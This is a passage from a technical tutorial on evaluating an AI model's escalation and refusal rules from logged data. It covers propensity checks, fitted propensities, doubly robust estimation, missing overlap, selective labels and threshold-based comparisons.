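Checking the average weight catches the first two errors but misses the third, in which the weights are too small for low-risk requests and too large for high-risk ones. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) points out that the expected weight is 1 for *any* new policy if the propensities are right, so the developer can repeat the check with other policies, including ones that nobody intends to launch. With 0.14 for every request, candidate A's average weight is 1.60, which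 exposes the error. The check doesn't use outcomes, so the developer can't use it to pick the propensities that give the best result.

**Counts of decisions.** *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) compares how often a decision occurs with how often the propensities predict it should. If the propensity for high-risk requests were 0.40, the log should contain about 1,200 escalations, but it has 1,400. This check works well for recorded propensities but is a weak test of fitted ones, because a standard logistic regression always predicts the right total on its own training data. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) notes that comparing decisions with logged propensities can detect severe errors but cannot certify that the logging was correct.

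A covariate balance check tests whether the requests that count towards the estimate resemble the whole log after weighting, as they should. Analysts usually measure this with the standardised difference, which is the gap between a feature's weighted average and its average in the whole log, divided by its standard deviation. *Research Attitude and Interest among Cancer Survivors with or without Cognitive Impairment* required every difference to be below 0.1, both for single features and for combinations of them. If every request is given a propensity of 0.14, the high-risk share has a difference of 1.29 and fails badly. But the error in candidate A's propensity gives a difference of only 0.095, which passes, even though the error moves the plain estimate by more than A's entire gain. Balance checks also cover only the features that the developer measured, and a conversation has many others.

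*An Evaluation Toolkit to Guide Model Selection and Cohort Definition* (2019) includes calibration plots, which show predicted against observed frequencies. On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, the gap between 0.03 and 0.05 is barely visible, but it adds 0.51 to the plain estimate for candidate B. The developer should therefore plot small propensities separately, on a logarithmic scale. A single plot for all requests would also hide the third error, so each risk group needs its own plot.

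An estimated success rate of 1.41 is clearly wrong because it exceeds 1, but an estimate of 0.895 can also be wrong and still look reasonable. Bounded estimates never exceed 1, so they can't reveal errors in this way. It is therefore worth computing the plain estimate too, even if nobody plans to use it.

**Effective sample size** is a poor test of the propensities, because a bad model can increase it. In the running example, ignoring the risk label raises B's effective sample size from 610 to 1,400. *Beyond IPS* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated advertising data. As the researchers hid features from the model that estimated the weights, the effective sample size rose from 59% to 100% of the log, while the error on new ads rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The weights became equal only because the model no longer had the features it needed to distinguish the policies.

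Extreme weights are worth inspecting individually. Kang and Schafer advise treating them as a possible sign that the propensity model is wrong, rather than simply deleting the cases. If the old assistant escalated a request of a kind it usually didn't escalate, that case is one of the few in the log that show what escalation does for such requests.

Robins and colleagues suggest a broader test for cases where no single model is clearly right. The analyst fits several propensity models and several outcome models, then computes a doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one of the propensity models is correct, the estimates that use it should differ only by sampling error, whichever outcome model they use. A wide spread means the answer depends heavily on the choice of models. Close agreement is less conclusive because the models may share a mistake. If they all omit a hidden confounder, neither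 this comparison nor the other checks will reveal it.

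## Flexible models of the old policy and the precision they allow

Errors in fitted propensities can bias an estimate. But if the developer fits the propensities well, and to the same log that the estimate uses, the estimate can be more precise than one based on the old system's exact probabilities.

### Why a fitted propensity can beat the true one

Suppose 100 requests are alike in every way that matters. The old assistant escalated each of them with probability 0.5, and every escalation succeeds, so the true success rate of escalation is 1. By chance, the assistant escalated 60 of them. With the true propensity, each of the 60 gets a weight of 2, and the plain estimate is 120/100, or 1.2. A developer who instead estimates the propensity by counting escalations in the logs gets 0.6, which gives a weight of 1.67 and an estimate of 1.0. If the assistant had escalated 40, the estimate would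 have been 0.8 with the true propensity and 1.0 with the counted one.

With the true weights, the estimate depends on the number of escalations in the log, even though that number carries no information about how well escalation works. This happens because the true propensity describes what the assistant does on average over many logs, while the weights have to correct the mix of decisions in this particular log.

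With a single group of requests, fitting the propensity gives the same answer as self-normalising. With several groups, it corrects chance imbalance in each group separately. If the old assistant in the running example had escalated 420 low-risk requests instead of 400, the fitted propensity would be 0.0525 and the weight 19.05. The plain estimate for candidate B, which escalates everything, would then stay at 0.90 instead of rising to 0.938.

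Fitting the propensities reduces the standard error of B's plain estimate from 0.038 to 0.0092, the same reduction as collecting 17 times as much data. But self-normalising with the true propensities already reduces it to 0.0095, so most of the gain comes from fixing a weakness of plain weighting. Herren and Hahn (2023), in *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*, call plain weighting with true propensities "perverse" because adding a constant to every outcome can make its variance arbitrarily large. Fitting has a clearer advantage over self-normalising when success rates differ widely between groups. If high-risk escalations succeeded only 10% of the time, B's standard error would be 0.012 with self-normalising and 0.0095 with fitted propensities.

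### The efficiency theorem and its conditions

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem concerns the average difference between two decisions, such as escalating and answering, and also covers the average outcome of a single decision, which is candidate B's value. They showed that weighting by a sufficiently flexible estimate of the propensity reaches the *efficiency bound*, the smallest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can have without further assumptions about the outcomes. For a policy value, the bound is

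n × variance = average of w² × σ²(x, a) + variance of v(x)

where w is the correct weight, σ²(x, a) is the variance of the outcome after decision a in context x, and v(x) is the average outcome in context x with the candidate in charge. The first term is the noise in the outcomes, which matters more where the weights are large. The second comes from chance variation in which requests arrived. For B the terms are 0.844 and 0.010, so the standard error is √(0.854/10,000), or 0.0092.

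Plain weighting with the true propensities adds a third term. For a candidate that never chooses at random, it is

average of [(1 − p)/p] × m²

where p is the propensity of the candidate's decision and m its average outcome. This is the cost of chance variation in how often the old policy made each decision. For B it is 13.8, sixteen times the bound itself.

The theorem requires that there be no hidden confounder and that the propensity stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The context must consist of r numbers within fixed limits, and the propensity must be an extremely smooth function of them, with at least 7r derivatives, so ten features would require 70. The propensity model is a logistic regression on powers and products of the features, and the number of terms must grow with the log but more slowly than n^(1/9). At that rate, a log a thousand times as large would allow only about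 twice as many terms. Categorical features such as the risk label are easier to handle because the developer can fit each category separately.

The usual standard error formula also misses the gain. A developer who puts fitted propensities into it will still get about 0.038 for B, four times the correct figure. Hirano and colleagues correct each request's contribution for the effect of fitting. For B, the corrected contribution is

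wᵢyᵢ − V − [m(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)] × [Tᵢ − p(xᵢ)]

where V is the estimate, p(xᵢ) is the propensity of escalation, and Tᵢ is 1 if the old assistant escalated the request and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of these numbers divided by √n is the right standard error. Hirano and colleagues also suggest the bootstrap, in which case the developer should refit the propensities in every resample.

Algebraically, the corrected contribution equals the one a doubly robust estimate would have with a perfect outcome model. In *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, Su, Mou and colleagues (2023) explain that this happens because fitting the propensity also implicitly approximates the outcome, using the features in the propensity model. The better those features predict the outcome, the closer the variance gets to the bound. A feature that predicts the outcome can therefore be worth including even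 if the old system ignored it.

### How many features the advantage survives

Each extra feature also adds error to the fit. Su and colleagues studied a logistic propensity model with d features, fitted to a log of n requests, and assumed the model was correct. Fitting it adds a bias of order d/n to the estimate, while the sampling error is of order 1/√n. The bias is therefore negligible only if d² is small compared with n. With 10,000 requests, the limit is around 100 features, though the theory does not give the exact constant. They also derived a correction that estimates the bias and subtracts it. With this correction, n needs to grow only as d^1.5, which raises the limit to around 460 features.

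In their simulations with 1,000 cases, the estimates with true, fitted and bias-corrected propensities were about equally accurate up to roughly 60 features. Beyond that, fitted propensities gave the least accurate estimates and true propensities the most accurate. A small error in the model did more harm than a large number of features. In one simulation, the fitted model omitted an intercept of 0.1, the difference between propensities of 0.50 and 0.475. The fitted and bias-corrected estimates then had large biases even with few features, and their 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time.

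True propensities are still useful when there are many features, because they show which contexts the developer can merge. Suppose the log also records which of 20 languages each user wrote in, and the old assistant ignored it. Counting by risk and language means estimating 40 propensities, some from very few escalations. A developer who knows the true propensities can see that only two values occur, merge the requests into two groups, and count within each. Herren and Hahn proved that merging lowers the variance if the ignored feature doesn't affect the outcome either. If it does affect the outcome, the finer groups can be more precise, and Herren and Hahn then describe the weighting as "direct regression adjustment in disguise".

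An earlier paper, Herren and Hahn (2020), *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores*, tested this on simulated data with two yes-or-no features, of which only one affected the decision. The true propensities were 0.3 and 0.7. "Re-fitted" in the table means that they used the true propensity as the only input to a new logistic regression on the sample. The figures are standard deviations of the estimated effect over 10,000 simulated data sets:

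| Propensities used | 15 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Fitted on both features | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| True, re-fitted | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Re-fitting is also useful when most of the log has no outcomes. Suppose a developer has a million requests with recorded decisions, but reviewers have graded only a random 5,000. Fitting a propensity model doesn't require outcomes, so the developer can use all million requests to get an accurate model. A second, one-input logistic regression then adjusts the propensities to the decisions in the 5,000 graded requests, which corrects the chance imbalance in that sample. The weighted estimate uses only the graded requests.

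### Sequences of decisions

In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) tested fitted propensities on tasks with many steps, where the weight is a product over steps. On a small grid-navigation task, replacing the true probabilities with fitted ones improved plain weighting, self-normalised weighting and a doubly robust method. On a second task, where an agent steers a point towards a goal, fitting improved plain weighting but made little difference to the self-normalised version.

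They also checked whether the fit has to use the same data as the estimate. Fitting on a separate log gave large errors in small samples and eventually did about as well as the true probabilities, but no better. Fitting on both logs together gave a partial gain once there was enough data. Only fitting on the evaluation log alone beat the true probabilities at every sample size. In the example of the 100 requests, a separate log would not improve on the true probabilities because it might have 47 or 52 escalations, and neither number would correct for the 60 in the evaluation log.

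Chance patterns in the log can also link later actions to earlier ones, making it look as if the old policy used memory when it didn't. Hanna and colleagues found that letting the fitted policy depend on past steps reduced the error further when there was a lot of data but increased it when there was little. An assistant's conversations rarely repeat, so it is safer to use the simpler fit, which leaves out past steps.

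The results were less clear with neural networks. On two simulated robots, the network that best predicted held-out actions gave estimates with a lower average error than the true probabilities did, although the difference was not statistically significant for one robot. For the other robot, a smaller network that predicted less well had about 25% less error than the best predictor. The estimates also drifted during training. They started too high, because the fitted probabilities of the logged actions were too small, and ended too low as the network overfitted. In the running example, a model that memorised every old decision would assign each one a propensity of 1, and B's plain estimate would fall to 0.108.

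### Why a forest or a neural network can fail in plain weighting

The errors of a small, correct propensity model help the estimate because they mostly mirror the chance imbalance in the log. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, also makes systematic errors. It averages each request with others grouped with it as similar, so an unusual request can get a propensity that fits more ordinary ones. Chance imbalance doesn't offset these errors, so they bias a plain weighted estimate.

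Estimates from flexible models also converge slowly. Suppose the relative error in the weights shrinks as n^(−1/4), a good rate for a flexible model. With 10,000 requests the error would be about 10%, and if the errors all had the same sign, B's estimate would be off by 0.09, ten times its best possible standard error. As the log grew, the bias would shrink more slowly than the standard error, so the confidence interval would become more misleading. With a million requests, the bias would be 0.028 and the standard error 0.0009, making the bias about 30 times as large.

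Das, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies*, measured the problem in simulations with 200 cases and nine features. The true effect was 2, and a logistic regression on all nine features was the correct propensity model. They also tried models without two of the features that affected both the treatment and the outcome. The table gives average estimates over 1,000 simulated data sets, with a correct outcome model in the doubly robust columns:

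| Propensity model | Plain, all features | Doubly robust, all features | Plain, two missing | Doubly robust, two missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.08 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| Random forest | 2.68 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Support vector machine | 2.16 | 2.02 | 0.96 | 2.01 |

Even with all nine features it needed, the forest overestimated the effect by a third. Das and colleagues attribute this to unstable weights from propensities near 0 and 1, but the forest's estimates varied only half as much as the logistic ones. The main problem was bias, which the low variance made harder to notice. A typical 95% interval for the forest would have run from about 2.2 to 3.1, excluding the true effect. The forest did better with two of the features missing, presumably because two errors partly cancelled.

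### Improving the weights

One remedy is *undersmoothing*, making the propensity model more flexible than is best for prediction. Tuning a model for prediction adds some bias in order to reduce the noise in each propensity. A policy value averages over thousands of requests, so much of that noise cancels while the bias remains. A developer first finds the settings that best predict held-out decisions, then loosens them in small steps, repeating the covariate balance check after each step and stopping when the differences are no larger than chance would produce. The minimum number of terms in Hirano and colleagues' theorem has a similar purpose.

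It is hard to know when to stop, because a model that is too flexible memorises the logged decisions. For one of their simulated robots, Hanna and colleagues found that the estimate had the lowest error slightly before the point of best prediction, whereas undersmoothing would suggest stopping after it. They looked for a better stopping rule but did not find one.

*Balancing weights* do not require a propensity model. For candidate B, the developer chooses some features and weights the escalated requests so that each feature's weighted total equals its total in the whole log. Many sets of weights usually do this, so the developer uses the least variable set. In the running example, balancing the risk label means that 400 low-risk escalations must represent 8,000 requests and 1,000 high-risk escalations must represent 2,000, so the weights are 20 and 2, as before. If there were 420 low-risk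 escalations, the low-risk weight would automatically be 19.05 and the high-risk weight would still be 2.

If the average outcome of escalation is a weighted sum of the balanced features, the estimate is unbiased even without a model of the old policy. But balancing the average risk score and the average message length does not balance their combination, so long high-risk messages could still be too rare after weighting. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) points out a similar weakness in methods for sequences of decisions, where weights can meet every balance condition the analyst imposed and fail others.

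*Calibration* corrects the model's probabilities while keeping its ranking of the requests. Suppose a forest correctly separates low-risk from high-risk requests but gives them escalation probabilities of 0.02 and 0.60 instead of 0.05 and 0.50. B's plain estimate would be 2.02. In isotonic regression, the developer sorts the requests by fitted probability, groups neighbouring ones, and replaces each group's probability with the share that the old assistant escalated. If a group has a lower observed share than the group ranked just below it, the developer merges the two. The probabilities become 0.05 and 0.50, and the estimate returns to 0.90.

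Van der Laan and Kallus cite several studies in which calibrating propensities or weights improved estimates for single decisions, and they extend the method to long-run frequencies of situations and actions. But calibration can't separate requests that the original model scored alike. It would not change a model that predicts 0.14 for every request.

### Cross-fitting and the product-rate condition

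The doubly robust estimate is a better place for a flexible model, because its bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensities and the outcome model. The developer does have to keep each model from scoring the requests it learned from. An outcome model that had memorised the log would have residuals of zero, so the weights would have nothing to correct. Cross-fitting prevents this:

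1. Split the log at random into, say, five parts, keeping all of a user's requests in the same part.
2. Set one part aside, and fit the propensity model and the outcome model on the other four.
3. For each request in the part set aside, predict the average outcome under the candidate, then add the weighted residual.
4. Repeat for the other four parts and average the results over the whole log.

The remaining bias is limited by

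|bias| ≤ (typical relative error in the weights) × (typical error of the outcome model)

where "typical" means the root mean square, with decisions made as the candidate would make them. For the usual confidence interval to be valid, this product must shrink faster than 1/√n, which is the *product-rate condition*. It holds if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), or if one is slower and the other makes up for it. With 10,000 requests, a 10% error in the weights and a ten-point error in the predicted outcomes allow a bias of up to 0.01, about as large as B's standard error. Halving both errors cuts the limit to 0.0025.

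Hanna and colleagues' advice to fit and weight on the same data matters for the precision of plain weighting, where only the fitted propensities can correct the chance imbalance in the log. A doubly robust estimate corrects this imbalance with its outcome model, so cross-fitting can take the propensities from other data.

A developer who knows the true propensities can simply use them. In *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) proved that with known propensities, a cross-fitted doubly robust estimate reaches the efficiency bound as long as the outcome model approaches the truth, however slowly. Their result also covers logs from several old versions. The best estimate divides by the average probability across versions, and knowing which version handled each request does not lower the bound. This settles the choice between balanced and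 weighted estimates if every version saw the same kind of traffic.

In the simulations by Das and colleagues, a correct outcome model kept every doubly robust average within 0.02 of the truth, even with the forest. When they also removed two features from the outcome model, the averages ranged from 1.87 to 2.16. This failure was much milder than the one in Kang and Schafer's simulation, but the design was less demanding. The propensity and outcome models lacked different features, so each could partly compensate for the features missing from the other.

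Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, designed an estimator for logs without propensities. They first fit the old policy by maximum likelihood. They then choose the outcome model that minimises the estimated variance of the final estimate, instead of the one that predicts outcomes best. This variance calculation accounts for the propensities being fitted. Both models go into the doubly robust formula. If the model of the old policy is correct, no other doubly robust estimate with the same fitted propensities has a smaller large-sample variance. If the outcome model is also correct, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound.

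A simulation with ten possible actions and 10,000 cases used a correct model of the old policy and a wrong outcome model. The method's mean squared error was 0.68 times that of plain weighting with the true propensities. The ratio was 0.76 for plain weighting with fitted propensities and 0.74 for an older doubly robust method, so most of the improvement came from using fitted propensities instead of the true ones. In further tests on classification data, the old policy had only one unknown number, so these results do not show how well the method works when the old policy is hard to model.

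### Long texts reduced to embeddings

When the context is a conversation, analysts often give it to a propensity model as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. If the embedding has 1,000 numbers, 10,000 requests are far too few for plain weighting. By Su and colleagues' rule, a logistic regression on the embedding would need roughly a million requests, or about 32,000 with their bias correction. Both figures assume that the logistic model is correct. The smoothness condition in Hirano and colleagues' theorem would require 7,000 derivatives, which nobody could check.

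A more realistic plan is to start with the few variables the old system is known to have used, such as its risk score, and add a compressed version of the embedding with perhaps 20 to 50 numbers. If the log has many ungraded conversations, the developer can fit the propensity model to all conversations, then re-fit it on the graded ones with a single input. The resulting propensities are best used in a cross-fitted doubly robust estimate, whose outcome model can also use the text.

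Compressing a conversation into an embedding may discard the detail that triggered the old decision. An embedding can capture that a message is about medicine but lose the dose. If the old assistant escalated messages that mentioned large doses, the dose becomes a hidden confounder even though it is in the stored text. The developer can look for such losses by reading conversations where the model gave the old decision a low probability.

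None of the methods in this section can correct for a missing variable. If the running log had no risk label, or anything that could stand in for it, even a doubly robust estimate with the best possible models would put B's value at 0.771, the raw success rate of escalated requests. With a million requests, the 95% interval would run from 0.769 to 0.774, but the true value is 0.90.

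## Requests on which the old system always decided the same way

Weighting relies on some randomness in the old decisions, and many safety rules have none. If an assistant refuses exactly when a risk score exceeds 0.8, the score fully determines its decision, so every propensity is 0 or 1. Overlap fails on any request where the candidate rule would decide differently, because the log has no outcomes for the candidate's decision on requests with that score.

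To illustrate the problem, suppose every request in the running example has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the high-risk label covers scores above 0.5. The old assistant escalated high-risk requests that scored above 0.8 and answered the other high-risk requests, instead of tossing a coin. Half of the 2,000 high-risk requests scored above 0.8, and scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1. The log still has 700 successes in 1,000 high-risk escalations and 400 in 1,000 high-risk answers. Nothing changes for low-risk requests.

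Candidate A escalates every high-risk request, including 1,000 requests (10% of the traffic) of a kind the old assistant always answered. With the true propensities, A's plain estimate is 0.79, which effectively counts all 1,000 as failures. The self-normalised estimate is 0.878, which effectively assumes that they would succeed as often as the rest of A's requests. The log contains no escalated requests of this kind, so it provides no evidence for either assumption.

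### How a fitted model hides the gap

A developer who has to fit the propensities may not notice the gap. A model that uses only the risk label predicts 0.50 for every high-risk request, so each high-risk escalation gets a weight of 2 and A's estimate is 0.86, the same as with the coin toss. The average weight is 1 and the weighted share of high-risk requests is 20%, so both checks pass. But the escalated requests have an average score of 0.90, and half their weight represents requests with an average score of 0.65.

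A logistic regression on the risk score can also mislead, because it fits a smooth curve. It might give a request that scored 0.7 an escalation probability of 0.01 when the true probability is 0. That estimate wrongly implies that the old assistant escalated one such request in a hundred and that a larger log would contain more of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that estimated propensities are rarely exactly 0 or 1. They distinguish structural failures of overlap, which come from how the groups differ, from random ones, which come from chance or a poor propensity model. More data can fix only the failures that are due to chance.

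Counting decisions helps to distinguish requests that the old system would never escalate from those that it escalated rarely. If 1,000 requests have a fitted escalation probability of 0.01, about ten should have been escalated, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 23,000. With only 50 such requests, that chance is 61%, so finding none would be weak evidence that the system never escalated them. The developer should count decisions in narrow bands of every variable that the old system may have used, and plot the fitted escalation probabilities separately for answered and escalated requests. If the old system's code survives, reading it is quicker. Logs from an earlier version with a different threshold may contain some of the missing decisions.

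### Stricter and looser rules

When the old system followed a fixed rule, some candidate rules are much easier to evaluate than others. Suppose an assistant refuses requests that score above 0.8, and the developer is considering a stricter threshold of 0.7. The old assistant answered 600 requests with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and reviewers judged 90 of the answers harmful. The stricter rule would have withheld those 90 answers along with 510 harmless ones. The developer can count these without weights because the old assistant answered every request in that range.

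The log doesn't show how the 600 users would have reacted to a refusal. Some would have rephrased the question until they got an answer, in which case the rule would prevent fewer than 90 harms. Others would have left or gone to a worse source. The log contains refusals at scores above 0.8, but those users had asked riskier questions and may have reacted differently.

A looser threshold of 0.9 is harder to evaluate. If the old assistant refused 400 requests with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the log has no answers to them, and anywhere from 0 to 400 of the answers the new threshold would allow could be harmful. A team that trusts only what it can count will therefore tend to tighten its rules, because it can count the harm a stricter rule would prevent but not the benefit of the answers a looser rule would allow. Each stricter rule also leaves fewer answers in future logs.

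D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry at a company that made very small loans. When a proposed system would have rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, the company could use the repayment record to tell which decision was right. It had no such record for applicants whom the officer had rejected and the system would have accepted, because they had not received a loan.

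### Selective labels

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where courts can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing them. The paper's method, called contraction, relies on differences in leniency between decision-makers.

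Suppose requests go to human reviewers at random. A lenient reviewer answers 90 of every 100 requests, and 18 of the answers are harmful. A strict reviewer answers 70, and 9 are harmful. The developer applies the candidate rule to the requests the lenient reviewer answered and removes the 20 that the rule ranks as riskiest. If 6 of the remaining 70 answers were harmful, the rule answers as many requests as the strict reviewer with three fewer harmful answers. All 70 outcomes are in the log, so the developer doesn't have to predict any.

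Contraction can work even when reviewers notice things that aren't in the log. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. But it cannot evaluate a rule that answers more requests than the most lenient reviewer did. It also sets aside the 10 requests that this reviewer refused, although the candidate might have answered some of them.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues as another that relies on near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers with different decision rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomised which bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge would decide with a computed recommendation. They then asked how well the algorithm would have done alone, although it never decided a case.

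In the hearings without a recommendation, the algorithm was stricter than the judge in 195 of 943 cases and more lenient in 89. Outcomes without cash bail were available for the 195 but not for the 89. D'Amour shows that, in the simplest version of the comparison, the range of possible differences in error rates is twice as wide as the share of cases in which the judge was strict and the algorithm would have been lenient. The factor of two arises because each unknown outcome would make either the judge or the algorithm right and the other wrong. Here the range is about 19 percentage points wide, and combining both arms of the trial narrows it.

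Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They could reach the finding about the algorithm partly because it was stricter than the judge in most of the cases where the two disagreed.

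These studies treat the result of the strict decision as known or irrelevant. This is reasonable for a lender, who neither gains nor loses money on a loan it never made, but less so for an assistant, whose refusals and escalations have consequences of their own. Estimation is also harder if the old decision-maker saw information that the log lacks. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges. It gives single estimates only when there is overlap and there are no hidden confounders.

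### Worst-case bounds

When the new rule makes a decision that the old system never made for that kind of request, the safest assumption is that the outcome could be any possible value. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the policy value into a part with overlap, which weighting can estimate, and a part without overlap, which is bounded by setting every outcome to the lowest possible value and then to the highest. The distance between the bounds is the share of traffic without overlap multiplied by the range of the outcome.

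For candidate A, the supported part contributes 7,900 successes. The other 1,000 requests could add anywhere from 0 to 1,000, so A's value is between 0.79 and 0.89. The old policy's value of 0.832 falls within that range, so we cannot tell from the log which policy is better.

The calculation does show that Candidate A beats the old policy if humans would resolve more than 420 of the 1,000 unsupported requests, or 42%. The assistant resolved 40% of them by answering, and the extra two points make up for the resolutions lost on low-risk requests that A would no longer escalate. It is much easier to ask the review team whether it could resolve more than 42% of these requests than to ask it to estimate A's value.

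### Missing exploration and small samples

An estimate can be uncertain because the log is too small or because the old system never tried what the candidate would do. Bottou and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, measure the two separately. They set a limit on the weights and give a weight of zero to any case above it. Let Ȳ be the expected weighted outcome after this, W the expected weight, and M the largest possible outcome. As with clipping, the missing weight limits the error:

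Ȳ ≤ value ≤ Ȳ + M × (1 − W)

The range between these limits is the *inner interval*, which reflects missing exploration. The *outer interval* is an ordinary confidence interval for Ȳ and reflects the sample size. For candidate A, the average weight is 0.9 because a tenth of its traffic has no support. The inner interval is therefore 0.79 to 0.89, and the outer interval adds about 0.009 on each side. Ten times as much data from the same assistant would reduce that margin to about 0.003, but the inner interval would still be 0.10 wide.

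A wide outer interval is a reason to keep collecting the same kind of data, while a wide inner interval is a reason to change how the system collects data, for example by adding deliberate randomness. The average weight is useful before any outcomes arrive because it shows how much of the candidate's behaviour the log covers. It has to be computed from the true propensities, because the fitted value of 0.50 would make it 1 and hide the gap.

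Bottou and colleagues tried this on the Bing search engine, where a minimum score determined which ads appeared above the search results. For five weeks, the engine multiplied these minimums by a random number that was usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million pages of results. They used the records to estimate the effect of raising or lowering the minimums. The inner intervals were narrow within the range the random numbers covered and widened sharply outside it. As a check, they also lowered the minimums by about 18% on separate traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates.

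### Changing the population

Statisticians often deal with poor overlap by estimating an effect for the part of the population where overlap is good. *Trimming* drops cases whose propensities are too close to 0 or 1. *Overlap weights* give a case with propensity e an importance of e × (1 − e), which is largest at 0.5 and is zero at 0 and 1. Overlap weights give the smallest large-sample variance in the family of weighting schemes that Liu, Wang and colleagues review.

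The drawback of these methods is that each estimates the effect for a different mix of requests. In the original running log, with the coin toss, escalation raises the success rate by 5 percentage points for low-risk requests and 30 for high-risk ones, or 10 points overall. Overlap weights give 19 points, because high-risk requests make up 57% of the reweighted population. Trimming propensities below 0.10 or above 0.90 removes every low-risk request and gives 30 points. Each estimate is correct for its own mix of requests, but only the 10-point figure describes the traffic that the assistant receives.

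In the log with the fixed threshold, every high-risk request has a propensity of 0 or 1, so both methods would drop them all. Trimming at the same limits would also remove the low-risk requests, leaving none. Overlap weights would leave only the effect of escalating low-risk requests, which candidate A never does.

In conversations, overlap can also fail at a later turn for reasons that depend on earlier decisions. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, designed weights that address this problem when comparing two fixed sequences of decisions. The weights depend on how each person's history would have developed under both sequences, so no system could apply them in practice. They accept this limitation in order to isolate the effect. They also warn that if the two sequences lead to histories with too little in common, the estimate falls to zero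 even when the true effect is not zero.

A developer can instead change the candidate to fit the log. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, compared three ways to learn a new policy when support is missing: forbidding unsupported actions, predicting their outcomes, and considering only policies close enough to the log. They found the third particularly effective because it controls the risk explicitly. In the running example, a version of A that kept the old decision wherever support was missing would have a value of 0.830. The log gives a reliable estimate of that value, but this version leaves out the change the developer wanted to test.

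### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A fixed threshold also creates something close to an experiment. Requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, but the old assistant answered the first and escalated the second. Suppose 40 of 100 answered requests just below 0.8 succeeded, and 70 of 100 escalated requests just above it did. Escalation then appears to raise the success rate at the threshold by 30 percentage points, give or take 13. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Because requests above the threshold are slightly riskier, analysts usually fit a trend on each side and compare the two trends at the threshold. The comparison fails if users can adjust their wording to score just below it.

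Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies*, extended the idea to rules with many inputs. For each logged case, they make many small random changes to the context and use the share of these in which the old rule would have chosen each action as an approximate propensity. This share is 0 or 1 far from a decision boundary and between the two near one. A regression on the cases near the boundary estimates the difference in value between the two actions. The candidate's value is the old rule's value plus this difference multiplied by the change in how often the action is chosen.

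The last step assumes that escalation has the same benefit in every context. That is false in the running example, where escalation helps high-risk requests six times as much as low-risk ones. Without that assumption, the method is valid only for small shifts in the threshold. It would suit a candidate that escalates above 0.78, but candidate A moves the threshold to 0.5. Still, A does at least as well as the old policy if the average benefit on the unsupported requests is at least two points, far below the 30 points at the threshold.

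Narita and colleagues applied their method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace. A model with more than 200 inputs predicted how much a coupon would increase each new customer's purchases, and the company offered coupons to the top 80%. Near the cut-off, the researchers estimated that coupons increased spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a band they used. Simply comparing all customers would suggest that coupons don't work, because those who were offered coupons spent slightly less than the others. The narrowest band had 2,758 of the 89,486 customers, and its estimate of 35% had a standard error of 59 percentage points. The wider bands gave clearer evidence that offering slightly more coupons would be profitable.

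Threshold comparisons can also show how people react to moderation. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement, and the system hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. User reports and other systems could also trigger or block an intervention, so crossing a threshold changed only the probability of one. Analysts correct for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in that probability. If crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowers later violations by 5 percentage points, deletion lowers them by 10 percentage points.

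In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, including by other people. Users whose comments were deleted posted less for a while and then gradually returned to normal, but they continued to break the rules less often. Hiding comments had small and statistically insignificant effects. A developer could similarly compare users just above and just below a refusal threshold to see who rephrases and who leaves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that such results apply only at the thresholds.

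### Extrapolating from the cases that exist

An outcome model gives a prediction for any request, including those without support. The doubly robust estimate corrects the model's predictions with weighted residuals, but there are no residuals for decisions that the old system never made, so for requests without support it relies entirely on the outcome model. This requires the model to extrapolate accurately, an assumption that Khan and colleagues call "strong and unverifiable".

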